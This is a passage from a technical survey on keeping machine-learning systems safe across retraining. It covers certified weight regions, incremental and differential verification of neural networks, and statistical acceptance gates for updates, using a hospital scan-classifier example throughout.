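One reason not to verify the whole system again after every update is the work that proofs require, but in 2026 AI greatly reduced that work for one kind of proof. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely on its own, while a community of mathematicians had been working on the task since 2024.

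The following month, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years. Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The work also revealed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

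AI is also speeding up the verification of neural networks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built their verifier, vibecheck, in two months with the programming agent Claude Code. It came second of 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026.

It seems unlikely that a model could soon prove each new set of weights safe within the five hours before the next, at least for the requirements that people care about most, because proofs about code rely on things that learned weights lack.

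One of these is a clear requirement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the October proofs show the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on inputs under 64 megabytes and in a modelled computing environment. "Doesn't crash" means much the same for every program. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that the programming language implies this kind of requirement, so nobody has to write it for each program. Their example is Astrée, a tool that checks aircraft software of up to a few million lines for such errors, with very few false alarms. A programming language can't supply the requirement for recognising disease in a scan, because it doesn't define what a diseased scan looks like.

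Code is also divided into functions, so engineers can specify what each one should do, prove them correct one at a time and combine the results. The units of a neural network, as Bensalem and colleagues observe, don't have clear meanings the way a program's variables do, so there is no obvious way to divide the proof.

In theory, ordinary programs are harder to verify than neural networks. Urban and Miné cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no tool can decide for every possible program whether it is correct, whereas a ReLU network has only finitely many cases to check. But programmers write code for other people to understand, and mostly stay well away from the impossible cases. Training, by contrast, adjusts weights to reduce error and doesn't favour networks that are easy to reason about.

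Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't help when the claim is false. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, because failures are so easy to find. Even when a claim is true, its proof may be far too long to write down. Because of NP-completeness, most theorists expect this to happen for some claims that no bad input exists, no matter how good the prover is.

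AI-written proofs should be more useful for the parts of the system that don't learn. If Claude proved that the software running the hospital's network can't crash, whatever weights it loads, the proof would still hold after every retraining. Proofs could also cover some updates. When an agent learns by writing new tools for itself, the updates are code, so a prover could check each tool before the agent uses it, at least for crashes and memory errors. Those checks wouldn't show whether the tool does what the user wanted.

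### When full repetition is affordable

Repeating the proofs is realistic for small networks with few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks in the contest have five inputs, and all 186 questions about them fit within six hours. An engineer who retrained such networks every month could repeat the checks overnight. For smaller controllers, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, the contest's time limit is about 20 minutes for 12 questions, which would be short enough for daily updates. The engineer would still need a plan for questions that could be resolved before retraining but not after, since retraining can make a network harder to verify without making it less safe.

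Repeating the tests is realistic where updates are rare, so one option is for the hospital to retrain the program less often. Retraining twice a year instead of monthly would give the program's maker about 300 newly diagnosed patients for each test instead of 50, but the program could then go up to six months without being retrained on data from a new scanner.

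## Can a proof survive an update?

Repeating a full proof after every update is practical only for small networks or rare updates, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse an existing proof. Some prove the requirement for a whole range of weights before learning starts, then keep the learner inside that range. Others let the learner change freely, then recheck only the parts of the old proof that the change might have broken.

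### A region where every setting passes

An ordinary proof about a network covers one setting of its weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead prove a requirement for a connected region T around the current weights. They score the network with a function φ(θ, x, y), where θ is the list of weights, x is an input and y is its correct answer. Lower scores are better, and in their experiments the average score is the error rate. T is a certified region if, for every setting θ′ in T,

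average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ

The average runs over the source of the old data, and δ is the highest error rate the maker will accept.

This definition doesn't depend on where an update comes from, so the same certificate covers careful retraining, noisy user feedback and data chosen by an attacker, as long as the new weights are in T. The current weights are also in T and must therefore already meet the requirement. A region containing only the current weights would satisfy the definition but rule out all learning, so the researchers look for a large region. In practice they use boxes, in which each weight has its own interval.

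Suppose a program multiplies two inputs by the weights 2 and −1 and adds the results. For the inputs (1, 1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1, and it must stay positive. If each weight may move by up to 0.4, the first lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and the second between −1.4 and −0.6. The lowest score is then 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, which is still positive, so this one calculation covers every pair of weights in those ranges.

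Suppose that training on new data would change the weights to (0.5, −0.8), giving a score of −0.3. The maker can project these weights back into the box by clipping, which moves each weight to the nearest value in its interval. The first weight becomes 1.6 and the second stays at −0.8, so the score is 0.8.

Clipping keeps the requirement satisfied by discarding part of the update, possibly the part that mattered most for the new task. It can also discard harmless changes. For example, the weights (0.5, −0.2) would score 0.3, but the maker would still clip them because they are outside the box.

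### Following the intervals through a network

For a network with several layers, the researchers use interval bound propagation. They start with an input and an interval for each weight, and calculate the lowest and highest total that each unit in the first layer could produce. They then apply the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero, to both ends of each interval. The resulting intervals are the inputs to the next layer, and they repeat the process until they reach the output. The method works for any activation function that never decreases, and it takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

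A classifier scores each possible answer and chooses the one with the highest score. An example is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct answer is above the highest possible score of every other answer. The share of certified examples is a lower limit on the network's accuracy on that sample, anywhere in the box.

These limits can be far too wide. Suppose a unit's output, h, lies between 0.2 and 1.8, and the next layer calculates h − ½h. The true result is ½h, which is at least 0.1. But interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated, so it subtracts the highest value of ½h, 0.9, from the lowest value of h, 0.2, and gets −0.7. A check that the result is positive would then fail, although all the weights in the box meet that requirement.

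The method is also pessimistic across examples, because it picks the worst weights separately for each one, even though a single network can't have all of those weights at once. Both kinds of pessimism make the certified region smaller than it could be, but neither adds unsafe settings to it.

### Searching for a useful box

To find a large box, the researchers write its size and its requirement as one formula:

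L(α, λ) = size of the box + λ × (δ − worst-case error in the box)

Here α stands for the ends of all the intervals, and λ, which is never negative, is a price for breaking the requirement. The search alternates between two small steps. It changes α to increase L, which widens the intervals where this adds little error. Then it adjusts λ, raising the price if the worst-case error is above δ and lowering it if the error is below. (The paper prints both steps with the opposite signs, apparently by mistake.)

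Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search can't use its gradient and instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The resulting box can slightly violate the actual accuracy requirement, so the researchers calculate the finished box's worst-case accuracy and certify only that figure.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the two-weight example, the first weight can move by a and the second by b as long as a + b is less than 1. The box has the largest area when both are just under 0.5. But if the new task needs the first weight to fall to 1.2, the largest box wouldn't allow it, while a thinner box with a = 0.85 and b = 0.1 would.

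The same thing happened in the experiments. One search was still finding larger boxes after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. Later steps mostly widened the intervals for weights that hardly affected the output. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search. In later training, they choose the one closest to the proposed weights or the one that does best on the new data.

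A little data from the next task can help in choosing the box. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task averaged 20% with an ordinary box. The researchers then used some of the second task's data to find the weights that mattered most for it, and froze 82.5% of the weights. The search had to leave room for only the remaining weights to change, and accuracy rose to 73%. Without the advance data, the best result from freezing weights was 39%. The data affects only the choice of box, so a wrong guess about the next task makes learning harder but doesn't weaken the certificate.

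When tasks arrive one after another, the maker calculates a box of weights for each and keeps the model's weights in the overlap. The overlap can shrink with each task but never grow. A maker who still has some of the old data can instead calculate a new box around the latest weights, which gives them more room to change.

### Does the certificate cover future cases?

The worst-case error comes from a sample, so a certificate about future cases needs a margin for bad luck. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the simple learning bound described earlier. For a score between 0 and 1 and a sample of N examples, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − β if

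worst-case error on the sample ≤ δ − √( ln(1/β) / 2N )

Suppose the hospital will accept a program that misses up to 20% of patients with the disease. With 200 patients and β set at 5%, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so the worst-case error on the sample can be at most 11.3%. The current program already misses 20 of the 200, so the box can allow at most two more misses. With 2,000 patients, the margin falls to 2.7 points and the worst-case error can reach 17.3%, which leaves much more room for learning.

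This correction needs data that played no part in calculating the box. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a quantity fixed before the sample is drawn. If the box is already fixed, its worst-case error is such a quantity, and applying the inequality once covers every setting inside, including those that later training will choose. But the search widens the box until it only just passes on the examples it uses, so the box looks safer on those examples than it is, much as a model looks better on its own training data.

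The paper describes its evaluation data as held out from training, but the printed procedure trains the network and calculates the box on the same sample. As printed, the procedure gives a sound result about those examples but no valid 95% guarantee about new ones. A simple fix is to search for the box on one part of the data and certify it on another. This would be difficult for the hospital, because the second part would have to consist of diagnosed patients whose data had not been used in either the training or the search.

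If the maker saves ten boxes, certifies them on the same 200 patients and wants all ten certificates to be valid at once, the margin grows from 8.7 to 11.5 percentage points. The worst-case error could then be at most 8.5%, so a program that already misses 10% could not have a certified region.

### What the experiments allowed to change

The researchers tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by teaching a small network two digits at a time. They compared it with methods including ordinary training and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks but sets no hard limit on them. In the hardest version, the network had to tell apart all the digits taught so far without knowing which pair an image came from. The certified method was competitive with the others in this version, and it also gave a lower limit on accuracy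 for the earlier digits. With 15,000 stored examples of old digits, it outperformed a standard method that also stores old data.

Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the certified method, including 13 seconds to calculate the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. The extra 27 seconds are a small addition if the method replaces an evaluation that takes days.

The tests with larger models are less impressive than they may sound, because only a final layer adapted to new data. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the researchers trained a standard image network on two classes and then let only its final classifier learn the rest. For language, they trained a single layer to recognise hate speech from the numerical summaries of text that five large models produce. They certified a region for this layer on one dataset, then adapted it to five others.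 This gave useful lower limits on accuracy on the original dataset, sometimes with little or no loss of accuracy on the new data. In a similar test on judging sentiment in several languages, the method did about as well as elastic weight consolidation.

The large model stayed frozen in all of these language tests. They support using certified regions for a small classifier on top of a large model, for example in content moderation. Preventing the loss of refusals described earlier would require certifying a region for the large model's own weights, and the tests don't show that this is possible.

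InterContiNet, which Wołczyk and colleagues presented in 2022, already used a safe interval for each weight. It starts with large intervals and shrinks them until the network reaches a required accuracy. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, it tends to shrink them to almost nothing, and its learning rates ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰, a sign of numerical trouble. It was also slower in their digit test, taking 70 seconds. This is a rival's account, but the methods clearly differ in that InterContiNet searches for any region that works, while the later method searches for a large one.

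### Confining a learner that acts

The actions of a robot or other agent affect which situations it meets next, so a sample of past situations may miss the ones that an updated agent will reach. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem by listing every situation in which the agent could make an unsafe choice.

The method is tested on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. Engineers label an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading into a hole on the next step. For each square with at least one unsafe action, the list records which actions are safe. A short program can produce this list from a rule such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". This involves no sampling, so the certificate needs no allowance for an unrepresentative sample.

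The agent gives each action a probability and, once deployed, always takes the most probable one. The search for a region needs a smooth quantity, so it uses the total probability of the safe actions. A total above 1/2 does not guarantee a safe action. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe total is 0.61, but the agent takes the unsafe action. With two safe actions, the researchers therefore require a total above 2/3, so that the more probable safe action has more than 1/3 and any unsafe action has less. For up to M safe actions, the threshold is M/(1 + M).

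They then calculate a box of weights in which the agent meets this threshold on every listed square. Next, they move the holes and train the agent on the new lake, clipping its weights into the box after each step. The results below are averages over repeated runs. "Safe squares" is the share of dangerous squares on the old lake where the adapted agent still picks a safe action.

| Lake | Training on the new lake | Safe squares, old lake | Safe journeys, old lake | Goal reached, new lake |
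|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | No constraint | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | No constraint | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | Elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The 4 × 4 rows show that an average can mislead. An agent that chose safely on 94% of the dangerous squares still completed only 60% of its journeys safely, because one bad choice on its usual path is enough to make a journey unsafe. On the larger lake, SafeAdapt's guarantee led to some failures on the new task.

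In a second game, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. All the methods produced only safe journeys on the old layout, but with the two competing methods the agent chose safely in 93% of the dangerous situations. It didn't reach the situations where its choices were unsafe, so watching it play would not have revealed the problem.

The guarantee covers safety but not usefulness. On the small lake, the SafeAdapt agent never fell into an old hole, but in one run out of ten it stopped reaching the old goal. The guarantee also doesn't cover the new holes, which the agent learns to avoid only through its rewards. If a square has the same description in both lakes but no action that is safe in both, no agent can satisfy both requirements. This conflict doesn't arise in Frozen Lake because the agent knows which lake it is on.

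The method needs a finite list of situations and at least one safe action in each, which suits a small grid much better than a street. A car travelling at full speed a few metres from a wall has no safe action, so engineers would have to classify that situation as unsafe, along with the situations that lead to it. Identifying those requires knowing how well the car brakes. The main alternative, a runtime shield, overrides unsafe actions one at a time and leaves the weights unchanged. Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield can hide that the agent has forgotten how to behave safely.

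### Rechecking one layer at a time

Clipping may block the change that a new task needs. The alternative is to let training finish and then check whether the old proof still works. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this approach, incremental verification, as reusing one network's verification result on another network with the same architecture and similar weights.

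In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) start from a proof that stores a set of possible values for each layer. Every allowed input leads to values in the first set, S₁. Any values in S₁ lead to values in S₂, and so on until the last set, which contains only safe outputs. After an update, they check whether each new layer still maps its old set into the next one. If every layer does, the safety proof carries over. Each check involves one layer, and separate machines can run the checks at the same time.

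The stored sets are usually larger than necessary, so this works more often than one might expect. In one example, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and interval arithmetic puts a certain unit's value between 0 and 12. When the inputs' upper limit rises to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives the unit an upper limit of 12.4, which is outside the stored set. But an exact calculation for just these two layers shows that the unit never goes above 6.2. This is well below the old limit of 12, so the rest of the proof still applies.

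If one layer fails its check, the verifier can enlarge that layer's set and trace it through the later layers until the values fall back inside an old set. If they never do, the verifier has to analyze the remaining layers in full, and in the worst case the whole network. A failed check shows only that the old sets are not enough to prove the network safe, so the network may still be safe.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that steers by camera. They recorded new inputs as the car drove and fine-tuned its network several times. Rechecking the same network for a wider range of inputs took 0.2% to 5% of the original verification time. Rechecking a fine-tuned network took 4% to 38%, assuming that all the checks ran in parallel. The highest figure came from a network that was quick to verify originally.

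The available tools couldn't handle the full network, so the verified part began after the image-processing layers, which stayed fixed. The proof covered the range of signals that those layers had produced on recorded images, plus some margin, but not every image the camera could take.

### Verifying while the network learns

A robot that adapts to a person may change its weights many times a minute, so even a shortened proof can be too slow. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, by Wei and Liu, starts with a method that splits the set of inputs into many small pieces and bounds the output for each. After an update, it keeps the same pieces instead of splitting again. It also calculates the bounds for a small interval around each weight, so the result remains valid until a weight leaves its interval.

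That second step uses a small certified region. The intervals are five times as wide as the largest expected update, and the verifier computes new ones when the weights reach the edge. The weights can therefore move far from their starting values, as long as each new set of intervals is ready in time.

The researchers tried this on a network that predicts a person's movements, with 100 units in each hidden layer. Average verification time fell from 11.6 seconds to 3.9 when they kept the pieces, and to 0.43 when they added the weight intervals. When only the last layer was learning, the verifier could reuse its results for the other layers, which cut the time to 0.12 seconds. The speed-up of up to 100 times mentioned earlier comes mostly from this case.

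In these tests, the verifier confirmed the requirement for about 93% of the possible inputs and left the rest undecided. Verifying from scratch confirmed only slightly more, about 94%, so reuse accounts for little of the undecided 7%. A robot would still need some other protection for those inputs. The method also needs a way to handle an update that fails, and the paper leaves repairing the network to future work.

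### Reusing the list of cases

A complete verifier, which always reaches a yes or no given enough time, splits the problem into cases where individual units are on or off, then splits the hard cases again. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) noticed that a network and its slightly changed successor tend to need nearly the same cases. Their tool, Ivan, saves the tree of splits from the old proof and starts verifying the new network from the tree's final cases, which together cover the whole problem.

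Ivan also uses the old proof to identify unhelpful splits, removes them, and prioritises the useful ones from then on. In a small example, a proof from scratch requires nine calculations. Starting from the old final cases requires five, and removing one unhelpful split reduces this to three. In the most extreme real instance, the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28 and the time fell from 76 seconds to less than 2.

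A large update can slow Ivan down but can't make its answer wrong, because Ivan recalculates every case and splits further where necessary. With Cheng and Yan's method, the engineer must return to ordinary verification if a change is too large for the stored sets.

For updates to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues also prove how far the weights can move before the old cases stop being enough. The limit is the old proof's safety margin divided by the length of the layer's largest input. In the two-weight example, the margin is 1 and the input (1, 1) has length √2, so the weights can move a total distance of about 0.71. The proposed update to (0.5, −0.8) would move them by 1.5.

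In practice, how much time reusing an old proof saves depends heavily on the size of the change. A speed-up below 1 means reusing the proof was slower than starting again.

| Method | Change to the network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Yan | Fine-tuning, with the image layers fixed | 2.7 to 24 |
| Wei and Liu | Weights move by about 0.0005 per step | 27 |
| Wei and Liu | The same, in the last layer only | 94 |
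| Ivan | Weights rounded to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 |
| Ivan | Weights rounded to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Ivan | Every weight moves by 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Ivan | Every weight moves by 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Ivan | Every weight moves by 10% | 0.6 to 1.1 |

The rows come from different networks, machines and starting methods, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Ivan's rows are comparable with one another, and in them the benefit disappears as the change grows. Ugare and colleagues point out that moving every weight by even 2% is a bigger change than ordinary fine-tuning usually makes. But their main tests used rounding, which makes a network smaller and faster without teaching it anything. It is unclear how long the savings would last over a series of real retrainings, especially if each new proof starts from the previous one.

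Ivan sped up verification of image classifiers by an average factor of 2.4. If it did the same for the hospital's program, the proof about slight noise in 200 scans would take a little over two hours instead of five and a half, and would fit between updates five hours apart. This is an optimistic guess, because the largest network in Ivan's tests had fewer than 10,000 units.

### Bounding the difference between versions

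Differential verification compares the old and new networks directly and bounds how much their outputs can differ on any input in a given set. If the old network met the requirement by a margin larger than that bound, the new network meets it too.

Suppose both inputs in the two-weight example range from 0.9 to 1.1. The old weights (2, −1) then give a score of at least 0.7. An update to (1.8, −1.1) lowers the score by at most 0.33, so the new score is at least 0.37. ReluDiff, a tool that Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, calculates limits on this kind of change for networks with ReLUs. Ugare and colleagues describe their tool, Ivan, as complementary because it could speed up the comparison when there are many new versions.

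This could help where nobody can write down the full requirement. The hospital, for example, could require that an update never changes the program's score by more than a small amount on scans close to those the old version classifies correctly. The old version would then stand in for the missing specification, but this would also make it harder to correct any mistakes it makes on those nearby scans.

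We may also need to reuse a proof when the network stays the same but the question changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers this case. Its verifier records the combinations of on and off units it rules out while answering one question, and under certain conditions it can skip them in related questions. This suits a locked system whose range of inputs has changed. The recorded combinations may not stay ruled out after retraining, because the network has changed.

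### Why deep networks have little room to move

Both approaches work best on small networks and small changes, and interval bounds get looser with each layer. Suppose every unit adds up 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If each input is uncertain by 0.01, interval arithmetic gives the total an uncertainty of 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. The uncertainty grows tenfold with each layer, reaching 10 after three layers. In a real network many of these errors would cancel out, but interval arithmetic adds up their sizes as if none did.

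A small interval on a weight grows as it passes through each later layer, so it grows more if it starts in the first layer than in the last. A search for a large box therefore puts most of the box's width in the last layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may become effectively frozen.

Allowing only the last layers to change could defeat the purpose of an update at the hospital. The early layers of an image network detect edges and textures, and a new scanner may change exactly those. With the early layers fixed, the program has to process the new images using features it learned from the old ones. Anisimov and colleagues suggest switching to tighter methods of calculating bounds, but these take more computing time. No experiment here comes close to certifying a region for all the weights of a model with billions of them.

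### The proof is about the old task

A certified region guards against forgetting, where a system gets worse at something it could already do. If the hospital's program stays inside one, its accuracy on patients and scanners like the old ones can't fall below the certified figure. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest using this guarantee as evidence for medical change plans approved in advance, but it doesn't show that the program works on the new scanner.

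Even on the old task, the certificate covers only what the requirement measures. Suppose 2% of the hospital's patients with the disease have a rare form. A program could miss all of them and lose only two points of overall sensitivity, which might be well within the region. The maker could add a separate requirement for the rare form, but 200 patients would include only about four such cases. Hoeffding's margin for four cases is 61 percentage points, too wide for a useful certificate.

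The old requirement can also become wrong. If doctors found that some of the old diagnoses were mistaken, the program would have to unlearn part of its behaviour, and a region certified on those diagnoses could prevent this. The maker would have to discard the region and certify a new one. Rechecking has a similar problem because it reuses the old requirement along with the old proof.

A clipped update always passes its check, but clipping may have removed everything useful it learned, and the maker will discover this only by testing it on the new task. An unrestricted update may perform well and then fail its recheck, which wastes the training unless someone can repair the network. With either approach, the maker needs scans from the new scanner of patients whose diagnoses are known to find out whether the update is an improvement there.

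## How can a gate decide which updates to accept?

Once the maker has scans with known diagnoses, it can use them to compare the updated program with the current one. An acceptance gate is a rule that uses this comparison to decide whether to accept the update. It requires no proof and no access to the weights, so it works for any system whose answers someone can score.

A simple gate for the hospital might accept an update if its sensitivity is at most two percentage points below the current version's. This maximum allowed loss is called a non-inferiority margin. Allowing some loss is reasonable because an update that halves the number of false alarms may be better overall even if it lowers sensitivity by a point. A gate that required improvement on every measure would block that update.

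Now suppose that each of 12 monthly updates lowers sensitivity by one percentage point. Every update passes the gate, yet after a year sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 78%. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug can be almost as good as the one before while the last is much worse than the first.

A gate can also accept a worthless update by luck. Suppose it requires evidence of improvement and has a 5% chance of accepting any worthless update. If all 12 updates are worthless and the tests are independent, the chance of rejecting every one is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of accepting at least one is 46%. Testing more patients would make good updates easier to recognise, but it wouldn't reduce the rate of false acceptances, because the 5% is a setting of the test.

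### Which earlier version should an update have to match?

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats approval as online hypothesis testing, in which hypotheses arrive one at a time and later updates can depend on earlier decisions. For each update, the gate tests the hypothesis that the update is unacceptable, and approves it if new patient data reject that hypothesis. An update is acceptable if no performance measure falls by more than its margin and at least one improves.

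The manufacturer can propose any change, including a harmful one. It may have commercial reasons to do so, such as wanting a cheaper program that uses fewer measurements. Drug companies have sometimes altered products to extend a patent or to make comparison harder for competitors.

The paper compares four policies that test updates:

- Baseline compares each update with the original version.
- Reset compares it with the latest approved version.
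- BAC, short for bad approval count, compares it with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time.
- BABR, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, makes the same comparisons but allows more bad approvals when the system is clearly improving.

If the hospital's tests were perfectly accurate, Reset would produce the slide to 78%, while Baseline would stop it at 88%, two points below the original. If good updates had first raised the sensitivity to 95%, Baseline would still let it fall to 88%, whereas BAC and BABR would stop it at 93%.

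Real tests are sometimes wrong, so BAC also has an error budget. It gives each update an error rate, and the rates of all the updates in the current window must add up to no more than a fixed total, 0.2 in the simulations. When an update leaves the window, BAC can reuse its share of the total. Without a window, BAC could never reuse a share, and the gate would gradually lose the ability to approve anything.

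BAC can compare an update with every approved version without using extra error budget. It runs the comparisons from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad update only if it wrongly passes the comparison with the first version that the update fails to match, and the chance of that mistake is at most the error rate allotted to the update.

BABR earns extra budget whenever a version proves strictly better than the previous benchmark. If every approval earned budget, a manufacturer could exploit the rule by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

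Feng and colleagues simulated these policies 50 times in each of several situations, with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients that a program correctly leaves unflagged). The table gives sensitivity, averaged over the whole run in the last column. That average is higher when a policy approves good updates early.

| Policy | Updates get steadily worse: final | Updates improve, then fall and rise: final | Retraining on growing data: average |
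|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Accept everything | – | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The first column shows bio-creep. Each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns. Reset approved about nine of these updates, and both measures ended roughly seven points lower. (The paper leaves out accepting everything here because it always ends in a useless classifier.)

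Baseline did badly in the second column because the original version was weak. Almost any update could match it, including many that were worse than the version in use, and Baseline approved about 42 of them. Reset did as well as the stricter policies here, so a developer who tested it only in this situation would have seen no problem.

In the last column, the manufacturer simply retrained on more data each time, and nearly every update was good. Accepting everything beat BAC by almost ten points on average. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95%, so the gap came from BAC's delay in accepting updates. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how good the updates are, which nobody knows in advance.

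The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays the same. In one simulation, updates that were worse on average looked better at certain times, as a program might during a flu season. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for making no updates. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions stays reasonably stable before using BAC or BABR. They also suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years and an automatic gate handle the updates in between.

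### Using the same test patients again

These policies test every update on new patients. The hospital has 50 diagnosed cases a month, so it would like to reuse old ones. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of them from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measured how badly such reuse can go wrong.

In one simulation, a developer proposed 50 updates, all worse than the original, and tested them on the same 100 cases. The developer learned only whether each update passed, and after a pass changed the program further in the same direction. With an error rate of 10% for each test, the gate approved at least one worse update in 75% of runs. Performance was measured by AUC, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 for one that guesses. By the end, the gate's tests indicated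 that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

Most developers, unlike this one, aren't trying to exploit the test. But the simulation shows that even a single pass or fail result reveals something about the test cases, and that a series of results can be enough for a developer to overfit to them.

Limiting the feedback to one bit makes the problem manageable because it restricts how many different updates the developer could propose. There is one possible first update, two possible second updates (one after a pass, one after a fail), four possible third updates, and so on. Over 12 months that makes 4,095 possible tests. The hospital could divide a 5% error rate equally among them, allowing about 0.001% for each. This would be safe however the developer reacted, but each test would be so strict that almost no update would pass.

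Recycling makes this less wasteful by giving an approved update's share of the error rate to later tests. The gate can also account for the strong dependence between results, since successive versions of a program tend to make the same mistakes. In a simulation with mostly good updates, 15 tests and 800 cases, equal division approved two updates on average, recycling approved 4.5, and the best method approved 5.5. In the best method, the manufacturer writes down in advance exactly how it plans to retrain, and the correction is smaller when the actual updates stay close to the plan. All of these methods kept the risk of approving any unacceptable update at 10% for the whole series.

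### When the patients change

Reusing old cases doesn't help if the patients are changing. Feng (2020) addresses this problem in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* with a method called learning to approve. The method also lets the system make no prediction, for a fixed penalty. At the hospital, a doctor would then read the scan unaided.

The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from never approving an update to approving nearly all of them. After each batch of patients, it multiplies each strategy's weight by a number that is smaller the more errors the strategy made. The deployed program then combines the versions the strategies select. One strategy always abstains, so the weight shifts to it if every version starts failing.

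This limits the average error over the whole period to the penalty for abstaining plus a chosen margin. The limit holds even if the patients change in response to the program, as long as no version's error rate can jump by more than a stated amount between periods. The limit is fairly loose, since the margin in the simulations was 60% of the penalty for abstaining.

No single strategy did best in all four simulated situations. Repeated statistical tests worked well when the patient population was stable but badly when it shifted just after each approval. The version of the method that searched over 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four standard strategies in every situation.

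Feng also tried it on ten years of records from intensive care units, where a program predicted which patients would die in hospital. The original version's error score rose slowly from 0.08 to 0.10. Retraining every quarter and accepting every update brought the average down to 0.075, while the method achieved about 0.08. The gate therefore did slightly worse than no gate, though nobody could have known this beforehand. The hospital had also shifted the dates in the records to protect patients' privacy, which obscures some of the real change.

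For the hospital in our example, slow feedback is the main obstacle. The method needs correct answers for each batch before it adjusts the weights for the next, and the hospital may not discover a missed diagnosis for months. The method also assumes a limit on how fast patient data can change, which a new scanner might violate immediately.

### Evidence that can be checked at any time

In a traditional statistical test, the maker must decide in advance how many patients to include. If the maker instead checked the result after every patient and stopped as soon as it seemed convincing, the risk of a false acceptance would greatly increase, because a worthless update would have many chances to look good. But waiting for the full number wastes time when an update is obviously better.

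E-values avoid this problem. An e-value measures evidence as the money held by an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the new version is better. Both versions judge the same patients. The gambler wins when only the new version is right, loses when only the old version is right, and keeps the same amount when they agree. If the gambler stakes half of the money each time, a win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

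If the new version is no better, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The gate can therefore check after every patient and accept the update as soon as the money reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of accepting an update that is no better. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If there is one loss along the way, it takes ten wins.

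Suppose an update to the hospital's program catches 7% of patients with the disease that the old version missed, and misses 2% that the old version caught, so its sensitivity is five points higher. The versions disagree on only 9 of every 100 patients with the disease, and the new one is right on seven of those nine. At that rate, the money typically reaches 20 after about 200 diagnosed patients, or four months. The 12 years calculated earlier for a five-point improvement came from a much more conservative formula, which has to hold even if the two versions disagree on every patient.

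If each bet stakes half the money, the total tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. An update that wins 55% of them is a real improvement, but this gate would probably never accept it. Smaller bets can detect smaller improvements, but they take longer to confirm large ones.

### One decision at a time, or the whole run

Gates matter even more for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or notes, because these agents may propose hundreds of changes. The usual rule is to test each change on a small set of problems and keep it if the score goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this greedy rule with the e-value test just described, using stakes of one half and a threshold of 20.

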